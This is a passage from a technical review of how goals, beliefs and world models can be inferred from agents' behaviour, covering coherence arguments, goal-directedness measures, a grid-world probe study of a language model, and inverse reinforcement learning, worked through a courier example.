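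*There are no coherence theorems* criticises the arguments on different grounds. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't show that an agent that violates an axiom will lose anything. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The axioms therefore need separate support from money-pump arguments, which rely on further assumptions.

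Completeness is the hardest axiom to support. Suppose you can't rank a Fabergé egg against your long-lost wedding album, and you still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. You aren't indifferent between the egg and the album, because then you would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. If you start with the egg and the dollar, you might trade both for the album, then trade the album for the egg, and end up a dollar poorer.

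But nothing in your preferences forces you to accept them. You can follow the rule of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. The essay proves that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead. Real agents often don't know which trades are coming, but the essay argues that any loss may then be due to ignorance rather than a defect in the preferences. That is a fair point about rationality, although a training process that penalises losses would penalise these too.

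The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different things. The first holds that an agent with incomplete preferences between outcomes, such as eggs and albums, can't be represented as maximising expected utility. The second holds that every agent's behaviour can be represented this way if utilities are assigned to entire histories. Someone who keeps the album in one situation and takes the egg in another has no utility function over eggs and albums that explains both choices, but there is always a utility function over histories that does.

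### When consistency has consequences

A money pump does show that an agent is failing to maximise its utility if we restrict what the utility can depend on. Suppose the courier cares only about what it owns at the end of the day, and more money is always better. No utility function of this kind makes the three swaps optimal, so we can predict that a competent courier will refuse at least one of them. This prediction depends on the assumption that the courier cares only about final possessions, which doesn't follow from consistency alone.

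Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still a pressure towards goals, because an agent that already cares about outcomes but pursues them inconsistently has a reason to become more consistent. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also objects that Shah's argument, although technically sound, misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Both replies seem compatible with Shah's logical point. If developers train a system to achieve results, it may well come to care about them, but then the training is the reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, and coherence arguments only add an account of how such a system should choose.

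Another way to make goals informative is to require them to predict behaviour in new situations. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One searches possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly while the second plays terribly. Assuming that the first program is trying to win therefore predicts its moves under both sets of rules.

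The constructed 0/−1 reward fails this test. Suppose a courier has always taken the bridge, and one morning the bridge is visibly closed. If the courier's goal is to reach the clinic, we would predict that it will take the road, but if it is maximising a reward of 0 for taking the bridge and −1 for taking the road, we would predict that it will drive onto the closed bridge.

Describing the constructed reward also takes as much information as describing the behaviour it explains. On a map with 100 states and two actions in each, writing down the 0/−1 reward for a policy that doesn't randomise takes 100 yes-or-no answers, as many as writing down the policy itself. There are only 100 goals of the form "reach state k". If each has only one optimal policy, they can explain at most 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ policies, so an arbitrary policy is very unlikely to fit any of them.

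These restrictions still leave some cases unclear. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* counts "human well-being" as a goal but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", and offers no theory of what separates the two. Two groups of researchers have tried to replace this yes-or-no distinction with a numerical measure.

### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system by its mechanics or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that the better choice is whichever explains more with less effort. We could say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, but physics explains both why it falls and why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally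 simple. For a strong Go program, "it wants to win" is a far simpler explanation than a list of its internal weights.

To make this precise, they define a device by a direct rule from what it observes to what it does, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Let M_d be the average probability that the possible devices give to the observed actions, and M_g the average probability that the possible agents give to them. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

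P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Suppose the courier passes ten junctions, each with two turns, and always takes the one that leads to the clinic. No two junctions look alike, so a device needs a separate rule for each. We don't know the rule for a junction before seeing the courier's choice there, so each choice has a probability of 1/2, and M_d is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. For an agent heading for the clinic, only the error rate is unknown. Averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1, the probability of ten correct turns is 1/11. If the clinic is one of four equally likely destinations, M_g is at least 1/44, and the probability that the courier is an agent is at least about 96%.

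Now suppose the junctions all look the same and the courier always turns left, which is the right way to any given destination only half the time. A device needs only one rule, so M_d is 1/11. An agent would have to make five mistakes in ten turns, so M_g is 1/2,772. The probability that the courier is an agent falls to 0.4%.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wants to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move. The table gives −ln M_d and −ln M_g, so the lower number marks the better explanation.

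| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct trip to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. On the slow trip to the blue balloon, the triangle still looks like an agent, because a device would be unlikely to get there at all. In another trial, the triangle changed its destination partway through. It looked like a device on the assumption that each agent keeps a single goal, but like an agent if goals could occasionally change.

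The answer depends on which descriptions are available. If the goals come from a list of four, the constructed 0/−1 reward isn't among them, so it can't make everything look like an agent. If devices can be arbitrary computer programs, one of them can contain a planner, so an agent description can beat the device descriptions by at most the length of the planner's description. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their probability subjective.

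### Measuring how well a goal predicts actions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett. They measure how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility U than by assuming that it acts at random, and call this maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They don't compare agents with devices.

It first needs a prediction of what an agent pursuing U would do. Since the agent may not be perfect, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it could achieve. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. In an MDP, these policies have the form

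π_β(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))

where the sum runs over the available actions a′. For a single decision, Q(s,a) is the expected utility of the action. For longer tasks, it also takes into account that later choices will be partly random. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, and as β increases it approaches the optimal one. With |A| actions available at each step, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − ln(1/|A|) ) ]

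The sum runs over time steps, and the expectation over what the agent actually does.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting β gives the mouse's actual probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average log probability of its moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse reaches or avoids the cheese by accident.

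A mouse that always goes left is just as predictable, but it scores 0 for goal-directedness towards the cheese. It gets the cheese only half the time, and no value of β gives better predictions of its moves than a coin toss. If the utility could depend on the move itself, "go left" would explain its moves perfectly and the mouse would score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the agent's own actions. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative.

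Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. An agent that can't affect U always scores 0. When the utility is unknown, the score is the highest achieved by any utility in a chosen class. But the measure can't always distinguish terminal from instrumental goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's influence on a target passes through some intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as highly for those variables as for the target. For example, a courier who can affect next week's stock at the clinic only through today's deliveries will score at least as highly for the deliveries as for the stock.

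They tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to get past a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made its policy more random, the score fell towards 0. They then enlarged the target area from one square along each edge to four and looked only at optimal policies. The score for the true reward fell, because success in an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. When they searched for the best-fitting utility instead, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, as if its goal were to reach those squares in particular.

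### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the answer is no. They begin with altered versions of the mouse example. If there is no cheese, a mouse that searches for it does no better than one that wanders. If there is a black hole instead of cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They argue that in both cases the measure fails to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it.

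MEG gives every mouse without cheese a score of 0, however hungry it is. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence of a goal and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean the goal is absent. An observer who wants to know whether the mouse likes cheese would need to put some in the grid. An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a 2025 proposal by Everitt and others to measure an agent's abilities separately and then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

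Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, anything edible, or cheese today but not tomorrow. An observer can always add another condition to the goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit equally well with or without it. A single score for "goal-directedness towards cheese" doesn't show how the observer chose to describe the cheese.

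Other agents are a further problem for MEG, which assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't reason about it. Suppose two mice want the same piece of cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walked away may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides. Some models include agents' reasoning about each other, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially.

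They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted points into two groups, and a network's weights may be much harder to interpret than its activity during a task.

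Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe the fit between a system and a model of it, and recommend studying how agents behave in realistic simulations. Their conclusion about the measures seems right, and Orseau and colleagues would agree. But although the choice of states, actions and candidate goals is open to dispute, once these are fixed, anyone can recompute the score and check whether the goal predicts what the agent does next.

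### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of a model's behaviour with an examination of its internals. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a text version of an entire grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open spaces to mazes.

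On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were optimal, and on the largest, 78.7% were. All its moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6% were in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A goal should support this kind of prediction, because "it is trying to reach the goal square" applies equally well to the altered grids and the originals.

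The goal explained the model's behaviour less well when the grid contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

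They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it started to reason. The better type of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It located the model and the goal only roughly, but its estimates were less than two squares off on average. The researchers compared the model's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been pursuing the goal with a faulty picture of where things were.

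That figure needs some caution because two of the four directions are often optimal in an open space, so a wrong move on one map will sometimes be right on another by chance. The share was highest in fairly open grids, at 88.4%, and lowest in mazes, at 37.4%. The real grid also explained the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing a blurred map to give one exact position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the reconstructed maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, although this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

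Other probes tested for plans. The best probe predicted the next move 66.5% of the time from the model's activity just before it answered, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the next move only 41.5% of the time from activity before the model had reasoned, but it predicted sequences of five or more moves better from this earlier activity than from the later activity. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time from the earlier activity, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

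A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect on the model's moves. Replacing it in all layers at once changed the moves, but only when the replaced positions described the grid or came immediately before the answer. The reconstructed map may therefore be a by-product of whatever guides the model.

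## How far can an agent's goals be inferred from its behaviour?

We can know that an agent has a goal without knowing what the goal is. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and their recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

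Predicting an agent's behaviour in new conditions often requires a theory of what the agent wants, though copying the behaviour does not. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily that past sales are a poor guide to how people would respond to a lower tax. Rawat and Rust explain that Gillingham and colleagues therefore inferred buyers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax and used them to calculate what would happen under other taxes.

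### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start from an optimal policy and ask which reward functions would make it optimal. Suppose the reward R(s) depends only on the state. It is then the same for every action in that state, so an action is optimal when no other action leads to states with a higher average value. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition from the Bellman equation:

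P_π V_π ≥ P_a V_π for every action a

Here P_π and P_a are the transition matrices under the policy and under action a. Since V_π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

Suppose the courier always takes the bridge and collects R(clinic) once, when it gets there. Its policy is optimal if being on the bridge is worth at least as much as being at the first road stop. With γ = 0.9, this means that

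R(bridge) + 0.171 R(clinic) ≥ R(first stop) + 0.9 R(second stop) + 0.81 R(third stop)

A reward for reaching the clinic meets this condition. So do a reward for being on the bridge, a dislike of the road, and a reward of 0 for everything. The courier might even dislike the clinic, as long as it likes the bridge enough. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that fit a policy.

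Ng and Russell choose among the rewards that fit the observed policy by looking for the one that separates it most clearly from the alternatives. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the margin for the courier is widest when the bridge and the clinic get 1 and each road stop gets −1. This method rules out a reward of 0 for everything, but nothing in the courier's behaviour shows that it dislikes the road.

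### What random variation reveals

An agent that always takes the best action shows only which action is best. If it takes better actions more often, but not always, the frequencies also show how much better they are. The usual model is the one that MacDermott and colleagues use to measure goal-directedness, with β written as 1/λ:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ)

where a higher λ makes the choices more random. Rawat and Rust give two interpretations. In machine learning, the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions. In economics, the agent always takes the action it likes best, but some of its reasons are invisible to the observer, such as a traffic jam that morning. Both lead to the same formula.

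In this model, the value of a state is a smoothed maximum, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which shortens the formula for the policy to π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Now take logarithms and replace Q(s,a) with r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], the immediate reward plus the discounted value expected at the next state. Rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer can estimate π by counting the agent's choices, but has no way of observing V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function v can take its place:

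r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Adding γE[v(s′)] to both sides shows why. If v is the value function, the left-hand side becomes the action value. The right-hand side becomes λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and its smoothed maximum over actions is v(s) because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. So v satisfies the smoothed Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value function for this reward, and the resulting policy is π.

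Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number, v(s), for each state. More data from the same environment wouldn't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that no estimator can distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour.

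A courier with the usual reward and λ = 0.1 takes the bridge on 84.7% of days. An observer who knows λ can calculate that the bridge is worth 0.1 × ln(0.847/0.153) = 0.171 more than the road. If v is the courier's true value function, the formula gives a reward of 1 for arriving. If v is 0 everywhere, it gives −0.017 for turning onto the bridge, −0.188 for turning onto the road and 0 for everything else, including arrival. These rewards would describe a courier that never looks ahead and finds the road more unpleasant than the bridge. Cao and colleagues note that many inference methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. An assistant faces the same ambiguity when it has to work out whether Alice, in the example from Marklund and colleagues, likes vegetables or only wants to be healthy.

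The courier would react differently to a change in the route under these two rewards. Suppose a new tunnel leads from the first road stop straight to the third, so that the road takes three moves. If the courier wants to arrive, the bridge's advantage falls to 0.09 and the courier takes the bridge on only 71% of days. If it only dislikes turning onto the road, it still takes the bridge on 84.7% of days.

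The free terms resemble potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. But shaping calculates each added reward from the state the agent actually reaches, whereas the observer assigned each action a fixed number based on the old transition probabilities. The tunnel makes some of these numbers out of date.

### Watching the agent under different conditions

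The tunnel also helps the observer. Suppose the courier gets an unknown reward x for arriving and an unknown reward y for turning onto the bridge. Its choices before and after the tunnel opens give two equations:

0.171x + y = 0.171

0.09x + y = 0.09

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the courier wants to arrive and doesn't care about the bridge itself. A second courier with the same rewards but a γ of 0.5 would be just as useful as the tunnel, because that courier's choices depend on 0.375x + y.

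Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if an observer sees agents with the same reward choose under two different discount factors or sets of transition probabilities, the reward is determined except for a constant added to every step, provided the two environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

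The courier's map doesn't meet the condition. The courier has a real choice only at the depot, so watching it in two environments can't determine a separate reward for each of its six actions. The equations above worked because they had only two unknowns. They are also sensitive to error. If the observer's estimate of the first frequency were 83% instead of 84.7%, x would come out as about 0.85.

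An observer who can't change the environment may have to assume some of the agent's rewards. Economists often assume they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. If an observer wrongly assumes that taking the road and every later move have zero immediate reward, the calculation gives a reward of 0.171 for turning onto the bridge. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make bad predictions.

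### Gambles as evidence of strength

Random events in the environment can also reveal how strong a preference is. If a courier always chooses a bridge over a slower route, and both are certain to succeed, its choice shows only that it prefers early delivery to late delivery. Now suppose the bridge crossing can fail, which loses the parcel, while the slower route remains certain. The courier knows the odds, and it takes the bridge when the chance of success is 0.85 but the slower route when the chance is 0.75. If early delivery is worth 1 and a lost parcel is worth 0, late delivery must be worth between 0.75 and 0.85.

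The courier's usual value for late delivery, 0.81, is in this range. Further gambles can narrow the range, and if each one halves it, ten will reduce its width to less than 0.0001.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares sources of evidence by the reward functions that each leaves possible, even with unlimited data. Error-free comparisons between histories reveal only their order of preference. Preferences between gambles over histories also reveal each history's utility, apart from the choice of zero point and unit, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

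People's mistakes can also be informative. If someone is more likely to choose the worse of two histories when the histories are close in value, the frequency of their mistakes shows how close the values are. Noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than perfect ones, although Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

### Different rewards with the same average

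When an action has several possible results, the agent's choice depends only on their average reward. Suppose a courier has a 0.7 probability of making a crossing and delivering its parcel, and otherwise loses it. If the reward is 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 for losing it, the average is 0.7. The average is the same if the reward is 0.4 for delivering it and 1.4 for losing it. As long as the odds don't change, a courier that would rather lose the parcel behaves exactly like one that wants to deliver it.

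Skalse and colleagues prove that a noisily rational agent's policy leaves exactly two kinds of ambiguity about its reward function: potential-based shaping and the redistribution of reward between possible next states.

Changing the odds can make the two couriers choose differently. If the bridge's chance of success rises to 0.9 and the road stays the same, crossing is worth 0.9 to the courier that wants to deliver the parcel but only 0.5 to the one that would rather lose it. The first takes the bridge and the second takes the road. The choices at 0.75 and 0.85 in the previous example also rule out a courier that would rather lose the parcel, because such a courier would like the bridge less as it became safer.

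This ambiguity is a problem for anyone who learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another, for example by training a robot in a simulation. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ, the rewards that fit the original behaviour can have any average in the new environment. This result doesn't apply if the reward can't depend on the next state. The ambiguity is also harmless if the reward is used only to find an optimal policy for the original environment.

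### When the agent's beliefs are hidden

An observer may know the odds of a crossing without knowing what the courier thinks they are. Suppose again that the bridge is either open or closed all day and that the courier can't see which. It takes the road. It may doubt the bridge, giving it a 0.7 chance of being open, and value late delivery at 0.81. Or it may be patient, giving the bridge a 0.9 chance but valuing late delivery at 0.95. The road is the better choice for both, since 0.7 is less than 0.81 and 0.9 is less than 0.95. (A value of 0.95 corresponds to a γ of about 0.975. At that γ, the patient courier would phone the bridge keeper if it could, and so would the doubtful one, so a phone call wouldn't tell them apart either.)

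A gamble with announced odds would help show how much the courier values late delivery. If the courier knew that a crossing had a 0.85 chance of success, it would take that crossing if it valued late delivery at 0.81, but not if it valued it at 0.95. Once the observer knows this value, they can infer something about the courier's beliefs from its choices about the real bridge.

But this assumes that late delivery is worth the same whether or not the bridge is open. It may be worth more when the bridge is closed, because the clinic then runs short of supplies. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, explains why this is a problem. We can replace an agent's beliefs with any others that give every state some probability, and cancel out the change by multiplying the utilities in each state by

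old probability / new probability

For example, here are two descriptions of the courier that doubts the bridge. Losing the parcel is worth 0 in both.

| | Original description | Rescaled description |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that the bridge is open | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Early delivery when the bridge is open | 1 | 0.778 |
| Late delivery when the bridge is open | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Late delivery when the bridge is closed | 0.81 | 2.43 |
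| Expected utility of taking the bridge | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Expected utility of taking the road | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Every other option also has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so no bet on the bridge can distinguish them.

In Tsakas's main example, a woman thinks that her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money were worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, this limit would imply that she thought he had a 90% chance of recovering. But a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability assumes that utilities don't depend on the state, admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

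Tsakas's solution is to ask about something else in which the agent has no stake. Suppose someone tells the courier that the bridge is open, and the courier knows there is a 50% chance this person is guessing. The observer asks the courier to make two bets on whether the person is guessing, one that counts only if the bridge turns out to be open and one that counts only if it turns out to be closed. In either case, the courier has no other reason to care whether the person was guessing, so the bets reveal its real probabilities.

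If these probabilities are 0.424 and 0.857, their weighted average is the known 0.5 only if the courier, after hearing the report, gives the bridge a 0.825 chance of being open. By Bayes' rule, if the courier also knew the person was guessing, it would put that chance at 0.825 × 0.424/0.5, or about 0.7. A guess is no evidence, so the courier must also have put the chance at about 0.7 before hearing the report.

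Sometimes the observer already knows the goal. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. Researchers assumed this goal and restricted the form that the players' beliefs could take. They then used where the players aimed their serves to infer how the players thought each serve would affect their chance of winning. Economists more often assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. Under this assumption, if the bridge is open on 70% of days, the courier must believe that p is 0.7.

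Without such assumptions, there are far too many unknowns. With 100 states and two actions in each, a policy supplies 100 independent numbers, while describing the agent's beliefs about transitions could take almost 20,000. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this wider ambiguity, where both the reward and the agent's beliefs about its environment are uncertain.

### When the agent may be irrational

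All these methods assume that the agent chooses well by its own standards, apart from random variation. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting things, planning only a few steps ahead, or giving in to temptations they meant to resist. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents all of this by a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner also includes false beliefs, so the courier that doubts the bridge is a special case.

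To infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, an observer has to split its policy into a planner and a reward. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner turns that reward into that policy. A courier that drives straight to the clinic may be a good planner that wants to get there, or the worst possible planner that wants to stay away.

It is natural to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward yields the policy. Some absurd pairs are almost that simple:

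- a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that maximises only the next reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does
- a planner that minimises only the next reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does

A realistic account of someone's biases and desires is probably more complex than any of these. Changing the sign of the reward and reversing the planner also takes very little extra code, so every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.

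The argument depends on which programming language is used to measure the length, and Armstrong and Mindermann make only a semi-formal case that it holds for all reasonable languages. Their more basic point, which doesn't depend on the choice of language, is that an agent and its opposite would behave identically in every environment. Varying the conditions therefore can't distinguish them, although it helped with rational agents.

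An assistant that tried to serve someone without any assumptions about how that person plans could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that for any policy the assistant follows, there is a possible reward for which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss. They conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. People seem to have such assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The result therefore shows that we can't learn what people want from their behaviour alone, but leaves open whether we can learn it with the help of these assumptions.

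### Goals and environment in one description

Armstrong and Mindermann take the environment as known and let the planner vary. McGregor and colleagues instead treat the agent as rational and allow it to believe in any environment. Their combined description of goals and beliefs, called a teleo-environment, consists of an environment, which doesn't have to be the real one, and a success event that the agent may not notice. A teleo-environment fits an agent if no other policy would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

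Every system fits some description of this kind, if only because every policy is optimal when success doesn't depend on what the agent does. A description is more informative if it makes the agent's policy the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a description exists exactly when the policy is deterministic.

A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because it averages deterministic policies that must also be optimal if it is. But we can describe any deterministic agent as believing that it will lose any chance of success if it ever acts differently. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this description would often usefully explain a real agent. Their framework identifies which descriptions are consistent with behaviour but doesn't rank them.

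It does constrain how a description can change over time. In McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the chance of succeeding at least once is split into two parts:

P(success) = P(success now) + P(no success now) × P(success later | no success now)

Later actions affect only the last factor, which is calculated on the assumption that there has been no success so far. This is the reason for value-laden filtering, the rule by which the courier with two letters went to the other door.

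Suppose the courier is in thick fog with two copies of a letter. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the clinic is behind a red door and a 40% chance that it is behind a blue one. Even at the correct door, someone finds a letter only half the time. The courier leaves the first copy at the red door and gets no feedback.

An ordinary update leaves the chance that the clinic is behind the red door at 0.6. But the chance that the red door is correct and the first delivery, made there, failed is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, while the chance that the blue door is correct, in which case the delivery certainly failed, is 0.4. Given failure, the red door's probability is therefore 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the blue door's is about 0.57. The second copy should go to the blue door, which makes the total chance of success 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.45 for using the red door twice.

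Observations can still change where the courier should take the second copy. Suppose the courier sees a light that is twice as likely if the clinic is behind the red door, whether or not anyone has found the letter. The odds of red to blue, given failure, rise from 3:4 to 6:4. The probability that the clinic is behind the red door therefore returns to 0.6, and the second copy should go there too. An ordinary update would have raised that probability to 0.75.

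An observer can also describe the same behaviour by assuming ordinary updating and a different goal. Suppose only the first delivery counts as a success. Without the light, the courier is still 60% sure of the red door, but in half of those cases someone has already found the first copy. The second copy would therefore be the first delivery with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 at the red door and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 at the blue one, so the courier should still take it to the blue door. We can say either that the courier is 43% sure of the red door and wants any delivery to succeed, or that it is 60% sure and wants a first delivery. McGregor and colleagues prove that this change of goal is always possible and never affects any policy's chance of success.

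An agent with limited memory can violate the update rule, value-laden filtering. For example, the absent-minded driver doesn't remember having passed an exit. Among policies without memory, a random one can be the only optimal policy for the driver. But because of the driver's forgetting, no description of the driver's goals and beliefs that fits this policy can keep fitting it as value-laden filtering updates the description.

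## What do goals and policy together show about an agent's model of the world?

An agent's goals are hard to infer partly because nobody can see what it believes. But an observer who chooses the agent's goals can use its behaviour to find out what it knows about the world. This is the third inference in the triangle that Richens and colleagues draw between goal, policy and world model, and it requires a goal-conditioned policy.

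Suppose the courier makes deliveries all day and drives back to the depot after each one. An attempt to cross the bridge succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the courier on the bridge. The observer never sees a crossing but can work out this probability from the courier's choices.

### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

The observer asks the courier to do either of two things:

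- leave the depot by the bridge, then make n attempts to cross, of which at most k succeed
- leave the depot by the road, then make n attempts to cross the bridge, of which more than k succeed

The first move affects the chance of success only by committing the courier to one option, because the courier can always get back to the bridge, has no time limit and can't change the odds of a crossing. So the courier only has to work out which option is more likely.

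With ten attempts, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so at k = 6 the courier takes the road. The chance of more than seven is 0.38, so at k = 7 it takes the bridge. The switch comes at the median number of successes, which is close to nP. The observer estimates P as (k − ½)/n, using the k at which the courier switches, and gets 0.65. With 50 attempts, the courier switches at k = 35 and the estimate is 0.69. The observer only needs to see the courier's first move, so the courier never has to carry out the tasks. By asking similar questions about other states, actions and results, the observer can recover the rest of P̂(s′|s,a).

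Richens and colleagues also allow for imperfect agents. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Such an agent may choose the option less likely to succeed when the two chances are close, so it may not switch at exactly the best point. With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the courier still has to switch at exactly 35. Even with δ = 0.5, it can only switch at 34, 35 or 36, so the estimate lies between 0.67 and 0.71.

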